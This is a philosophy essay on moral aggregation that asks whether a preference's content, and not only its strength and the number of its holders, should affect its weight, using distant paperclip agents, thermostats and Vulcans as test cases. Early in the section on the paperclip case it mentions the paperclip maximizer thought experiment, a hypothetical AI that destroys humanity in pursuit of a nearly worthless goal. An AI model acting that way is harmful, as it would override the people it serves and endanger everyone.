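# Does It Matter What a Preference Is About? Content, Strength and Numbers in Moral Aggregation, with Preferences for Paperclips as the Test Case

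## Preferences, strength, and how they are added up

Moral aggregation means combining the preferences or interests of many individuals into one ranking of outcomes. Anyone who chooses between policies that help different people does this roughly, and a few moral theories, of which utilitarianism is the best known, make it the whole of ethics. Jeremy Bentham based the original version of utilitarianism on happiness and suffering. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2006) recounts how later writers mostly moved to preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total satisfaction of preferences.

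One person wants dinner, another wants a friend to recover, and a third wants a wilderness to stay untouched even if nobody ever visits it. The simplest form of preference utilitarianism gives these preferences equal weight if they are equally strong. Critics think that a preference's weight must also depend to some extent on what it is for.

A preference is an agent's ranking of one state of the world above another, and the agent is the preference's holder. In an example of Tomasik's, a woman leaves a guest alone in her living room for fifteen minutes with her private diary on the shelf. She prefers that the diary stay unread. The content of her preference, or what it is about, is that the diary stay unread, and its strength is how much she wants that. Her preference is satisfied if the guest leaves the diary alone and frustrated if he reads it, even if he puts it back exactly as it was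 and she never finds out. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, states the general rule: a preference that something be so is satisfied if and only if it is so. The holder need not know that the preference is satisfied, or feel satisfied.

Some preferences rest on mistakes. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe a man who wants to leave home at six because he wrongly believes he would otherwise miss the seven o'clock train. He would rather stay at home longer, and would leave at half past six if he knew the facts. Most preference utilitarians therefore count idealised preferences, meaning what the holder would want if informed, clear-headed and reflective. Greaves and Lederman add that idealising may involve correcting factual errors and removing contradictions, but not assuming beforehand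 that some pursuits, such as a life spent counting blades of grass, are worthless. Otherwise the result would depend on some other theory of value. Under this condition, a man who still wants to count grass after full reflection has an idealised preference for counting grass.

### Wanting something and being better off for it

What an agent wants often coincides with what is good for that agent, but the two are different. In Greaves and Lederman's example, a man gives five dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation so that one more child sleeps under a mosquito net. He gets what he wants, but he is very slightly worse off, as he knew he would be.

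Tomasik gives a harder case, in which a dying grandfather asks that his fortune go to his favourite grandson, and the only person who hears the request could keep quiet and give part of the money to charity. The grandfather cannot be disappointed, because he will be dead, and he never worried about it, because he trusted his listener. If his wish was about where the money went, keeping quiet still frustrates it. People disagree about whether this is also bad *for him*. Tomasik leans towards the view that frustrating such wishes is wrong in itself, though he is not sure.

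Philosophers who use preferences to define well-being usually deal with the malaria donor by counting only self-regarding preferences, those about the holder's own life. A preference utilitarian can do the same and add up how well each person's life goes, or she can add up everything people want, including what they want for distant children, forests they have never visited and their estates after they die. The two totals differ most for an agent whose main preferences have nothing to do with its own life.

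### The sum

Both totals, and all the disputed variants, fit one formula. The value of an outcome *x* is

V(*x*) = Σ (strength × content factor × degree of satisfaction in *x*),

where the sum runs over every holder and every preference of each holder. Degree of satisfaction goes from 0, if the holder gets nothing of what she wants, to 1, if she gets all of it. The content factor is a number that depends only on what the preference is about.

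On the content-neutral view, the factor is 1 for every preference, so it has no effect. Content weighting lets the factor vary, so a preference for one kind of thing may count half as much as an equally strong preference for another. A filter is the extreme case, in which some preferences have a factor of 0 and do not count at all. Restricting the count to self-regarding preferences is a filter, since it excludes preferences based on what they are about.

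Suppose three neighbours share a fund that can pay for one project. Ana wants her broken boiler repaired, with strength 8. Bela wants the statue in the square turned to face east, with strength 5, and Chen wants the same with strength 4. On the content-neutral view, the statue wins by 9 to 8. Now suppose we multiply preferences about the direction of statues by a factor of one half and leave preferences about warmth unchanged. The statue's total falls to 4.5 and the boiler wins. Any factor below 8/9 would reverse the result.

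Degrees of satisfaction become relevant when there is a compromise. Suppose turning the statue leaves enough money for an electric heater, which warms one of Ana's rooms and satisfies her preference to degree 0.5.

| Factor for the statue | Boiler repaired | Statue turned | Statue turned, and a heater for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (content-neutral) | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.5 (content weighting) | 8 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
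| 0 (filter) | 8 | 0 | 4 |

With the compromise available, the content-neutral view and the half-weight view lead to the same choice, and only under the filter does the boiler still win. If the choice is again just between the boiler and the statue, and two more neighbours want the statue turned, each with strength 4, the statue scores 8.5 at half weight and wins. A discounted preference can always win if enough people hold it, but under a filter no number of people is enough.

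The factor depends on whether a preference is about a statue or a boiler, so Bela and Chen get no less consideration as people. If Ana cared about the statue, her preference would get the same half weight. In that respect, content weighting is as impartial between persons as the content-neutral view, which makes it harder to dismiss as favouritism than it may first seem.

### Comparing strengths between holders

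The example works only if Ana's 8 and Bela's 5 are in the same units. Some measure of strength is necessary. Greaves and Lederman point out that if we merely counted satisfied desires, getting a new bicycle but no job would be as good for a person as getting the job but no bicycle, however much more she wanted the job.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, sets out a standard way to measure the strength of one person's preferences. The best thing that John could have scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Anything in between is scored by finding the gamble between best and worst that he would consider equally good. If he is indifferent between a particular job and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the job scores 0.7. The method works only if John's choices are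 consistent and he gambles so as to maximise his expected well-being. Some economists dispute the second assumption.

John's gambles give a scale for his preferences, and another person's gambles give a scale for theirs, but their choices don't fix how large a unit on one scale is in units of the other. If we double all of Ana's numbers, every choice she would make stays the same, including every gamble, but the boiler now beats the statue by 16 to 9 on the content-neutral view.

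List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people. A comparison of levels is about whether one person in one situation is at least as well off as another person in another. A comparison of units is about how large one person's gain from a change is relative to someone else's gain or loss. The sum above requires comparisons of units. Adding a constant to all of Ana's numbers would not change how the outcomes rank, because every total would change by the same amount, but multiplying her numbers is legitimate only if everyone's numbers are multiplied by the same factor.

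Economists have mostly held that comparing the strength of different people's preferences has no empirical meaning. List quotes Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1932 that nobody can look into another mind to measure its satisfactions. Binmore (2009) opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with Bentham's remark that one "might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Yet people make such comparisons all the time. In List's example, a cook drops the Marmite pâté in favour of chocolate crêpes because one guest finds Marmite revolting and the guest who loves it will hardly mind. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that without such comparisons, no procedure can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a short list of modest conditions.

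List argues that these comparisons are underdetermined by the evidence but still possible. Several scales may fit everything we can observe, but we can choose between them on other grounds. We could posit a fixed connection between strength and some observable sign of it, or give certain states of affairs a moral significance that anchors the scale. List is discussing felt satisfaction rather than the mere fulfilment of a preference, but both methods seem available here too. The second needs care in a debate about content, because anyone who anchors the scale by stipulating that torture is equally bad for everyone is using a judgement about what people want to measure how much they want it.

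### A common scale or intensity

One proposal is to give everyone the same scale, without looking into their minds. Under the zero-one rule, as Sevilla describes it, each person's best possible outcome scores 1 and their worst scores 0, and their preferences between gambles determine the scores in between. Tomasik discusses the same idea with a scale from 0 to 100.

He tests it on an agent with only two possible lives, one containing 62 cookies and the other 63. The agent prefers 63, so its best outcome scores 100, its worst scores 0, and the sixty-third cookie is worth 100 points. Another person will either have a fulfilling life or suffer many days of torture and then be killed. Her best outcome also scores 100 and her worst 0, so rescuing her is worth 100 points as well, and giving two such agents their sixty-third cookie would outweigh rescuing her.

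Tomasik concludes that the strength of a preference should reflect its intensity, at least when the question is what matters in itself. He grants that the common scale is cleaner and that it suits the analysis of bargaining, where only each party's own trade-offs affect the result. Sevilla objects to the zero-one rule for a different reason. If John is depressed even in his best possible circumstances while someone else is happy in hers, the rule still gives them the same score.

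In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that well-being must be something other than preference satisfaction. As Weintraub summarises it in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, his argument has three steps: the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences, the rule is unfair, and a conception of well-being that allows no acceptable comparisons is untenable. Sevilla explains the reasoning behind the first step. If choices are the only admissible information, and two people each have their first choice, nothing is left to tell them apart. Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the first step fail, and that the third step, if sound, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

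The first step does look like the weak one. It assumes that a preference is only a place in a ranking. Greaves and Lederman sketch an alternative they call primitivist, on which there are basic facts about how strongly each person wants things, and these strengths can be compared between people. They note that hardly anyone has developed this view. It is also unclear how to measure such strengths in practice. Tomasik considers the usual candidates. Willingness to pay gives most weight to the rich, bargaining power gives none to infants or animals except through those who care about them, and counting everybody the same leaves open what "the same" means.

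We can still assume that preference strengths are comparable when asking whether a preference's content matters. If strengths are not comparable, neither the content-neutral sum nor the weighted one works, so there is no choice to make between them.

Weighting preferences by intensity puts a person who wants to escape torture ahead of an agent who wants a sixty-third cookie, because we presume that the agent's preference is mild. If the agent wants the cookie as desperately as the person wants to escape, intensity is no longer a reason to put the person first. Anyone who still wants to put the person first must appeal to what the two preferences are about.

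The standard example of such an agent is the paperclip agent, whose only final aim is that more paperclips exist. It began as a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, paperclips made a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Should a preference for paperclips count as much as an equally strong preference for food, for a friend's recovery or for an end to pain?

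## The paperclip case and what it tests

The Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* entry traces the paperclip agent to conversations in about 2003 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the risks of artificial intelligence. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) describes a machine that could destroy humanity in pursuit of a goal that people would consider almost worthless. The danger distracts from the question of whose preferences count, so the version that matters in ethics is a harmless agent with the same goal.

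Suppose a huge population of paperclip agents lives in distant star systems and will never meet anyone from Earth or learn what anyone here has done. You have resources that could save human lives, spare animals from suffering or help build a good future for later generations. The same resources could build paperclip factories. There are so many paperclip agents that building the factories would produce the greatest total preference satisfaction. Preference utilitarianism in its simplest form therefore implies that you should let the people die and build the factories.

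In a second version, which goes back to Brian Tomasik, 99.99 per cent of all the agents in the world want paperclips. Do the others have a duty to make some, apart from anything they might gain by keeping the majority happy? In both versions the paperclip agents already exist, so we needn't ask whether it would be good to create them.

### How many paperclip agents it takes

Suppose we can use our resources either to save one person from torture or to build one paperclip factory. The person's preference to avoid torture has strength 1,000,000. Each paperclip agent has a preference of strength 1 for a world with the factory's output over a world without it. On the content-neutral view every content factor is 1, so with *n* paperclip agents the factory scores *n* and the rescue scores 1,000,000. The two options tie at 1,000,000 agents, and with any more than that, the view implies that we should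 build the factory.

The stronger each agent's preference, the fewer agents it takes to outweigh the person. If each agent wants the paperclips with strength 1,000 instead of 1, then 1,001 agents are enough, and if each wants them as much as the person wants to avoid torture, two are enough. Partial satisfaction raises the number needed. Paperclip agents always want more paperclips, so a single factory might satisfy each of them only to degree 0.001. It would then take more than a billion agents of strength 1 to outweigh the person.

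In the 99.99 per cent version, the result depends on how much the minority has at stake as well as on the percentage. Suppose that, in a world of 10 billion agents, 9.999 billion want paperclips with strength 1 and the remaining million do not. The paperclip preferences add up to 9.999 billion. If each preference against being tortured has strength 1 million, that total outweighs the torture of 9,998 people and exactly balances the torture of 9,999. If the whole minority faced torture, their preferences would add up to 1,000 billion, about 100 times the paperclip total, and the majority would lose.

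Most people who reject the factory will probably say that paperclips don't matter and torture does, which is an objection to the content of the agents' preference. But the case is unusual in several other ways, any of which might explain their reluctance.

One objection is to adding up many small preferences against one large one, whatever the small ones are about. If we replace the agents with ordinary people who would each like a slightly better dinner, again with strength 1, then 1,000,001 better dinners still outweigh one person's torture. Anyone who finds this just as hard to accept is making that objection. We can control for it by using two agents whose preferences for paperclips have strength 1,000,000, in place of a million and one agents with weak preferences. If the factory still seems the wrong choice, the size of each preference can't be the whole explanation.

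### Agents who can bargain

Imagine two worlds in which 99.99 per cent of the agents are paperclip agents without any feelings. In the first, every agent has the same amount of power. In the second, the paperclip agents all live inside a sealed box and can't affect anybody outside it. The minority in the first world has an obvious reason to make paperclips, since the majority could trade with it or crush it. That reason is gone in the second world. If we would make paperclips in the first world but not in the second, we are responding to the agents' power and giving no weight to their preferences as such.

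It may be hard in practice to separate moral concern for an agent from reasons to compromise with it. Tomasik points out that humans feel empathy largely because they evolved to exchange favours, so concern for other capable agents may come more easily than concern for small animals. An agent's ability to plan and make deals is clearly relevant to striking a compromise with it. He isn't sure whether he also gives that ability a moral value it doesn't deserve.

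Placing the paperclip agents in another star system helps rule out reciprocity, because they can't return a favour from there. But distance may not be enough if acausal trade is possible, as Pumo mentions it might be in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*. In acausal trade, two agents who can never affect each other still co-operate, each acting on what it expects the other to do. Remote paperclip agents might then build something we want because they predict that we would build something they want. So we must also stipulate that nothing the paperclip agents do depends on how we treat them.

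Pumo's essay, which its editor describes as extremely speculative, also shows how the old danger can return. Pumo gives moral weight to agents that have no feelings, yet he rejects the paperclip agent's goal, however much the agent wants it and whether or not it feels anything. Although this sounds like an objection to content, he says the trouble lies more in maximising an arbitrary goal at all costs than in wanting paperclips. His agent also wants to kill everyone and turn them into paperclips, which would destroy everybody else's choices, so the objection largely doesn't apply to agents who attack nobody.

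### Agents who would suffer if we refused

If the agents in the sealed box were miserable about the shortage of paperclips, we would have a reason to make some, even though the agents are powerless. But the reason seems to be their misery, which we could relieve just as well by cheering them up in some other way or by convincing them that the paperclips exist. If we would be satisfied with either of those, we care whether their preference is satisfied only because it affects how they feel.

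In the distant version, the agents never find out what we decide, so our decision can't disappoint them. They may still long for paperclips and feel sad that there are so few, but they will feel the same whether or not we build the factory.

Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will therefore see no value in the factory. That view is consistent, but it applies to far more than paperclips. If a preference doesn't count when its holder can't discover the result, then it isn't wrong in itself to read the private diary or to ignore the dead grandfather's wishes about his money. Anyone who thinks the diary's owner has a complaint needs some other reason for discounting the paperclip agents' preferences.

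### Factories and thermostats

People react very differently to the paperclip agent, commonly nicknamed Clippy, depending on whether they imagine it as a character or a machine. If Clippy cares passionately about paperclips and lies awake hoping that somebody is making more, it would be kind to make her a few, even if she never heard about it. It is much harder to see why we should do anything for Clippy's sake if it is a mobile factory whose clever software turns steel into paperclips without any inner life.

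Both versions of Clippy would choose paperclips over everything else. If a preference is only a pattern in what an agent does, their preferences may be equally strong. So when somebody refuses to build paperclips for the second, mindless Clippy, the refusal may have nothing to do with paperclips. She might be just as unwilling to help a mindless machine programmed to build hospitals on an empty planet.

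It isn't obvious why a preference should require consciousness. If it matters that agents get what they want, and a system without consciousness can want things, then excluding the system looks like favouritism towards beings that arouse our sympathy. But if attributing a preference is just a convenient way to predict behaviour, we can find preferences almost everywhere, including in viruses, economies and forest fires.

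Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room to be at that temperature, and whether we frustrate it when we open a window in winter. He is willing to say yes, to an extremely small degree, but he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. We could also set a minimum level of thought, feeling and memory below which preferences don't count at all, though he notes that people and animals can look like very complicated thermostats.

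Tomasik's judgement about the mouse implies that each thermostat's preference weighs less than a ten-millionth of the mouse's. As in the paperclip case, if that weight is above zero, some larger number of thermostats would still outweigh the mouse. Only a minimum level rules this out completely. It works like a filter, but sorts preferences by who holds them instead of what they are about.

Tomasik's own reactions vary somewhat between cases. He imagines aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, and thinks a preference utilitarian should care to some degree about their success. At the time of writing he didn't care about corporations apart from the people in them, but he was more inclined to care about alien agents that lacked consciousness. He suspects this is because he can imagine being the alien more easily than being the corporation, which would be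 a poor reason to give the alien more weight.

Tomasik also discusses Murray Shanahan's argument that general intelligence requires consciousness, because a mind that faces a new situation has to bring many of its parts together. If Shanahan is right, a mindless factory couldn't be very intelligent, and the second Clippy would be closer to a thermostat than to a rival civilisation. The question is open, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Tomasik also quotes, thinks an ideal problem-solver would not need anything like consciousness.

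### Wanting without feeling

Philosophers have examined similar cases in debating moral status. A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers uses two kinds of imaginary creature to separate consciousness from feeling. A philosophical zombie is as much like a human as possible but has no conscious experience. A philosophical Vulcan, a more extreme version of the *Star Trek* characters, consciously perceives, thinks and acts but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. It can still have goals, such as advancing science, because it judges them important.

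Chalmers would let a runaway trolley kill five zombies if that saved one conscious human. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He is inclined to believe that moral status requires consciousness, and finds it nearly obvious that moral status does not require feeling.

Chalmers supports the second claim with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is strange that the small step from faint feelings to none makes such an enormous moral difference. If they matter less, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which he thinks is plainly false.

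Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, denies that Vulcans have moral status. He observes that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a commute, even though the forest has no welfare of its own and may matter because of its value to others. Our horror at killing the Vulcan may have a similar source. Chalmers replies that killing the Vulcan still seems about as bad as killing a human, even if we stipulate that its death affects nobody else who matters.

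Smithies' main argument has two premises:

1. Nothing can be good or bad for a being unless the being has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give reasons only by disposing their holder to feel pleasure at the thought of the thing it wants.

It follows that a being that can't feel pleasure or displeasure has no welfare and so, for Smithies, no moral status. He supports the second premise with Warren Quinn's example of a man in a peculiar state that makes him turn on any radio he sees switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and turning on radios gives him no pleasure. Smithies thinks the man has no reason to turn them on and doesn't benefit from doing so. Making his motivation more complicated wouldn't change this, and a mindless paperclip factory looks like a more complicated version of the same case.

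Chalmers thinks that the man wants to turn on radios and has some reason to do it, though not a very good one. He adds that Vulcans are different because they believe their goals are important. Smithies answers that if the belief is unjustified, it can't justify acting on it, and if it is justified, it only passes on whatever reasons support it. Chalmers replies that the same argument would raise a problem for justified beliefs about mathematics. That seems a fair reply, though it leaves open what would justify a belief that paperclips are important.

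The Vulcan cases are limited evidence about preferences for paperclips, because they concern whether we may kill the Vulcan, and a being can have full moral status even if one of its preferences counts for very little. Chalmers also gives his Vulcans goals that most of us admire, such as advancing science and helping their families, so part of our respect for them could come from the content of those goals. A Vulcan who cared only about paperclips would be a better test.

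Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, instead distinguishes two senses of wanting, which he calls behavioural and attitudinal. You want something in the behavioural sense if you are motivated to bring it about, and in the attitudinal sense only if the prospect appeals to you. President George H. W. Bush once said that he hadn't wanted to accept some of the Democrats' demands but felt he had to. He wanted to accept them in the behavioural sense, because he did accept them, but the prospect didn't appeal to him.

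Mogensen follows Sumner and Heathwood in arguing that only the satisfaction of attitudinal desires makes anyone better off. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza to be polite does what she is most motivated to do, but still gives something up. A corporation can want things in the behavioural sense but not, it seems, in the attitudinal one, which explains why it can have aims without welfare. The same would be true of the paperclip factory.

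Mogensen then argues that the positive emotion behind an attitudinal desire might not have to be conscious. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw images of happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces didn't change how participants said they felt, but changed how much of a lemon-lime drink the thirsty ones poured and drank. The effect was slight, and Mogensen acknowledges that the evidence for unconscious emotion is open to dispute.

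Mogensen also uses a thought experiment of Shelly Kagan's. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot that has no consciousness, while its mother, another robot, desperately begs him to stop. Kagan and Mogensen both think the scientist should stop. Kagan thinks this is because the robots are agents, with preferences about their own lives that guide what they do. Mogensen objects that corporations are agents in that sense too, and breaking up a corporation doesn't provoke the same reaction. He thinks we respond to the robots' emotions. But it is hard to imagine a desperate plea without imagining that somebody feels desperate, so he puts only limited weight on the example.

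On Mogensen's account, a Vulcan without any emotions, conscious or unconscious, would gain nothing from getting what it wants. We might still owe it some kind of respect. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it.

Other writers disagree about whether consciousness should be a condition at all. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that a being without consciousness has no welfare, even if it has preferences. He quotes his opponents Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who ask why well-being should require consciousness if well-being can rise and fall without any change in experience. They cite Lin as saying that such a requirement seems "implausible and ad hoc" in theories based on desire, although Lin, as Smithies reports, argues that each basic component of well-being does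 require consciousness. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* reports that Shulman bases his case for concern about AI systems mainly on their desires and interests, and plays down whether they are conscious. *Why only conscious preferences matter* defends the consciousness requirement but allows that a preference can count while its holder isn't thinking about it, so long as the holder could become aware of it. This would include a sleeping person's wish to stay alive but exclude the factory's preference for paperclips.

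The following table shows whether different versions of the paperclip agent would have moral status, or welfare that getting paperclips could improve, according to three of these accounts.

| Version of the paperclip agent | Chalmers | Smithies | Mogensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious, with feelings about paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious, with no feelings or emotions | Yes | No | Not through its desires, but we may owe it respect |
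| Not conscious, but with something like emotions | Probably not, though he is unsure | No | Possibly |
| Neither conscious nor emotional | Probably not, though he is unsure | No | Not through its desires |

They agree only about the version in the first row, so that is the one to use to test whether content matters. In the other versions, someone can refuse to make paperclips because of what the holder is like, without considering what it wants.

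Doubts about consciousness may not even justify refusing the other versions. Chalmers considers a choice between killing one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, and says that in practice he would kill the chicken. He thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. Suppose the preferences of mindless paperclip agents have the same small chance of counting in full, and we multiply their weight by that chance. The factory then outweighs the person facing torture once there are more than a billion agents of strength 1. To rule out the factory however many agents there are, we would have to be certain that they don't count.

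### A version that isolates content

Choosing between a paperclip factory and rescuing someone from torture doesn't isolate the role of a preference's content, even if the paperclip agents are conscious and sincerely want paperclips. The choice greatly affects what the person feels but not what the agents feel, and we might save her for that reason alone. A better test would compare two preferences that differ as little as possible except in content.

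Imagine two populations of a million each, both in distant star systems. All their members are conscious, with feelings as rich as ours. We have a shipment of steel. Everyone in the first population wants us to turn it into paperclips and leave them on an empty moon. Everyone in the second wants us to use it for a memorial to their dead on the same moon. Each of them wants this with the same strength and would still want it after full reflection. None of them will ever learn what we did. They can't reward or punish us, and nothing they do depends on our choice. (A population that wanted somebody to suffer wouldn't be suitable here, because satisfying its preference would require a victim.)

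On the content-neutral view, the two projects are tied, and we may as well toss a coin. Consciousness, disappointment, bargaining power and the number of holders are the same on both sides, so anyone who thinks we should build the memorial must think it matters what the steel is for.

Most of us can imagine mourning much more easily than longing for paperclips, so we may assume without noticing that the mourners want their memorial more. Tomasik's suspicion about aliens and corporations is a reason to guard against this assumption. The test works only if we really accept that the paperclip agents care just as much.

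We can also use the comparison to measure how much content matters to someone. We keep the number of mourners at one million and add paperclip agents until she no longer minds which project we choose. If that happens at four million, she gives a preference for paperclips a quarter of the weight of an equally strong preference for the memorial. If no number is large enough, she is filtering out preferences for paperclips. If she doesn't mind when there are a million on each side, she gives the two preferences equal weight, as the content-neutral view does.

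## The case for counting every preference by strength alone

If a million agents want a shipment of steel for paperclips, and a million mourners want it just as much for a memorial, the content-neutral view implies that we may as well toss a coin to decide who gets it. Many people will find that hard to accept without an argument. There are at least four independent arguments for the view, so someone can reject one and still be persuaded by another.

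### Things matter because someone cares about them

Tomasik starts with a lifeless universe of stars and empty planets, where nothing seems to matter. He then adds a single organism, Chris, who cares only about fulfilling what he sees as his ethical duty to build domino towers. Since no other ethical principle exists, Chris ought to stack dominoes in what Tomasik calls a "quasi-universal sense". He next adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers. If she cares twice as much as Chris, Tomasik gives her view twice the consideration and concludes that it is best if nobody builds a tower. Repeating this for any finite number of organisms, each with finitely strong concerns, produces preference utilitarianism.

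The argument has three steps:

1. Where nobody cares about anything, nothing matters.
2. Once somebody cares about a thing, it matters, and it matters only because somebody cares.
3. So how much it matters depends only on how many care about it and how strongly.

From this starting point, weighting preferences by their content looks like interference. Suppose we find domino towers charming and multiply Dorothy's preference against them by 1/3. Chris now wins by 1 to 2/3, but our own preference decided the outcome, and nobody in his universe holds it.

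But step 3 doesn't follow. Even if nothing matters unless somebody cares, how much it matters might depend partly on what they care about, just as a fire needs oxygen but its size also depends on the fuel. The lifeless universe also contains no feelings, so a person who thinks that only experiences matter will agree that nothing matters there, but will draw a different conclusion.

The story also leaves out the difficult comparison, which is between preferences about different things. Chris and Dorothy disagree about the same thing, so Dorothy still wins if we multiply every preference about domino towers by the same factor. Tomasik separately imagines a universe whose only inhabitant is a mouse in pain. The mouse can't form the thought that it wants the pain to stop, but he thinks the pain still matters to it. Suppose the mouse is in Chris's universe, and Chris can relieve its pain only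 by giving up his tower, which he wants twice as much as the mouse wants relief. If only strength counts, he should finish the tower. People who sided with Dorothy may well side with the mouse, and Dorothy's case gives them no reason not to.

### The Golden Rule

Tomasik also appeals to the Golden Rule of treating others as you want them to treat you. He wants others to respect his preferences even when that wouldn't make him happier. An agent that cared only about his happiness would wipe out his concern for suffering and fill him with drugs. So, he reasons, the nicest way to treat others is to give them what they want, whatever it is. If we were the aliens who want to compute digits of pi, we would really care about the digits too.

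Putting ourselves in another agent's place works only if we imagine having its tastes as well as its circumstances. If I picture myself in a paperclip agent's place but keep my own tastes, I will want food and send it to an agent that has no use for it.

Tomasik came to think that the argument was "slightly circular". The Golden Rule is about how you would want others to treat you, so it assumes that preferences are what count. A hedonist could instead adopt the rule of improving other people's happiness as you would want to improve your own. Tomasik still thinks the ordinary rule is simpler and more general, because it covers preferences regardless of their content, while the hedonist's rule picks out one kind of content. But this generality is an advantage only if content doesn't matter, which is what the argument was meant to establish, so the argument seems more than slightly circular.

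It can also be unclear what an agent wants. Tomasik imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be brutally tortured, and whose desire grows stronger during the torture. He thinks a preference utilitarian would probably not have to satisfy this desire, and he doesn't discount it for its content. He compares a brain to an electorate voting on what to do. If a fault reversed the signal between the part of the pig's mind that feels and the part that acts, the pig would seek torture while most of the electorate voted against it.

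Strength still decides the matter on this account, but we measure it inside the brain instead of inferring it from behaviour. This can conflict with personal freedom. Suppose most of your neurons would accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a trip to an amusement park, but you refuse. Tomasik's intuition is that nobody should kick you, though he feels some sympathy for the overruled neurons. The account also gives no reason to discount the preference of a paperclip agent whose whole mind wants paperclips.

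The Golden Rule is also limited to one recipient at a time. When two people want incompatible things, putting yourself in each one's place gives you two answers and no way to choose between them.

### Hare and the fanatic

The philosopher R. M. Hare developed the same idea into the fullest content-neutral theory, universal prescriptivism, which he sets out in a 1976 essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*. Hare starts from the meaning of moral words. When I judge that I ought to do something, I prescribe it for every situation exactly like this one, whichever role I might occupy in it. Since I might be anyone involved, I have to give equal weight to everyone's equal interests.

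To combine those interests, Hare borrows a device from C. I. Lewis. The person deciding asks what they would want done overall if they were going to occupy every affected person's situation, one after another in random order. Each situation includes that person's idealised desires.

In the same volume, the economist John Harsanyi supposes instead that the judge has an equal chance of being anyone in society. A rational judge will then choose whatever gives people the highest average utility. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) spell out one of the assumptions, that a judge who had to take someone's place, tastes included, would rank the options just as that person does. This assumption makes the argument content-neutral. Tomasik objects that such thought experiments take equal weights for granted, since we could just as well imagine that the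 judge's chance of being each individual is proportional to that individual's brain size or power.

Hare's most important step for our purposes is to treat ideals, including the judge's own, as one more kind of desire. On his view, when I make a moral decision I have to set my ideals aside, and then count them only as the ideals of one affected person among others. For the purposes of the decision, "it makes no difference who has the ideal".

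Hare's theory rules out weighting preferences by their content. Suppose four agents each want, with strength 10, to cover a moon with paperclips, and I want to stop them, with strength 5, because I think it would be a dreadful waste. I can subtract my 5 from their 40, but I can't multiply their 40 by a tenth, because then my opinion of paperclips would determine how much everyone else's desires count.

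It also doesn't matter that the agents never learn what we did. Hare thinks frustrating a desire is against its holder's interests even if the holder doesn't know or has died. A clear-headed man may want above all that his children don't starve after his death. Anyone who promises him to look after them and then doesn't has harmed him.

Hare himself raises the most disturbing consequence. He imagines a Nazi whose desire not to have Jews around is so strong that it outweighs all the suffering that satisfying it would cause. Hare accepts that, on his theory, the Nazi ought to get his way. He adds that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, that we are unlikely ever to meet a fanatic who does, and that our reactions to such cases are a poor guide.

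Hare explains the last point by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life we rely on fairly general principles, which a good upbringing implants so deeply that we feel repugnance at breaking them. At the critical level, Hare imagines an archangel with complete knowledge and unlimited time, who works out the right answer to a specific case. The archangel also decides which everyday principles to teach, giving more weight to cases that are more likely to come up. Our horror at obliging the fanatic comes from principles that suit real life, where obliging fanatics would be disastrous.

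That may well explain why we shouldn't put much trust in our feelings about paperclip agents in distant star systems, but it doesn't change the verdict. Hare allows fantastic cases in critical thinking, where the fanatic's preference still prevails, as do the preferences of the paperclip agents if there are enough of them. His remark about actual Nazis also considers only how strongly one person desires something and ignores how many people desire it. If persecution frustrates a victim's preference of strength 100,000, then 100,001 people who each want the persecution with strength 1 outweigh the victim. Mild prejudice in a large population is not a fantastic case, so to condemn the persecution Hare would have to rely on further effects, such as the fear and resentment it causes.

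A critic can also refuse to set her ideals aside. She might sincerely prescribe that medicine come before paperclips in every situation, including those in which she is the one who wants paperclips. Her prescription is universal and favours nobody. Hare can reply that she would want the paperclips if she were in the paperclip agent's place. That is true, but she is judging now, with her present values. It is doubtful that the meaning of "ought" alone rules out her prescription.

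### Whose will is it?

Suppose you want to do something for a friend, purely for his sake. You can send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5 per cent the chance that humanity one day builds a utopia, which he won't live to see. He has thought about it carefully and asks you to do what you can for the utopia. If you buy the cruise anyway, because a cruise is better *for him*, he will understandably be annoyed, because you set out to help him and then gave him what you wanted him to have.

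Suppose we can give a man either a better chance of utopia in the distant future, which he wants with strength 10, or a cruise, which he wants with strength 3. If we multiply preferences about the distant future by anything less than 0.3, he gets the cruise.

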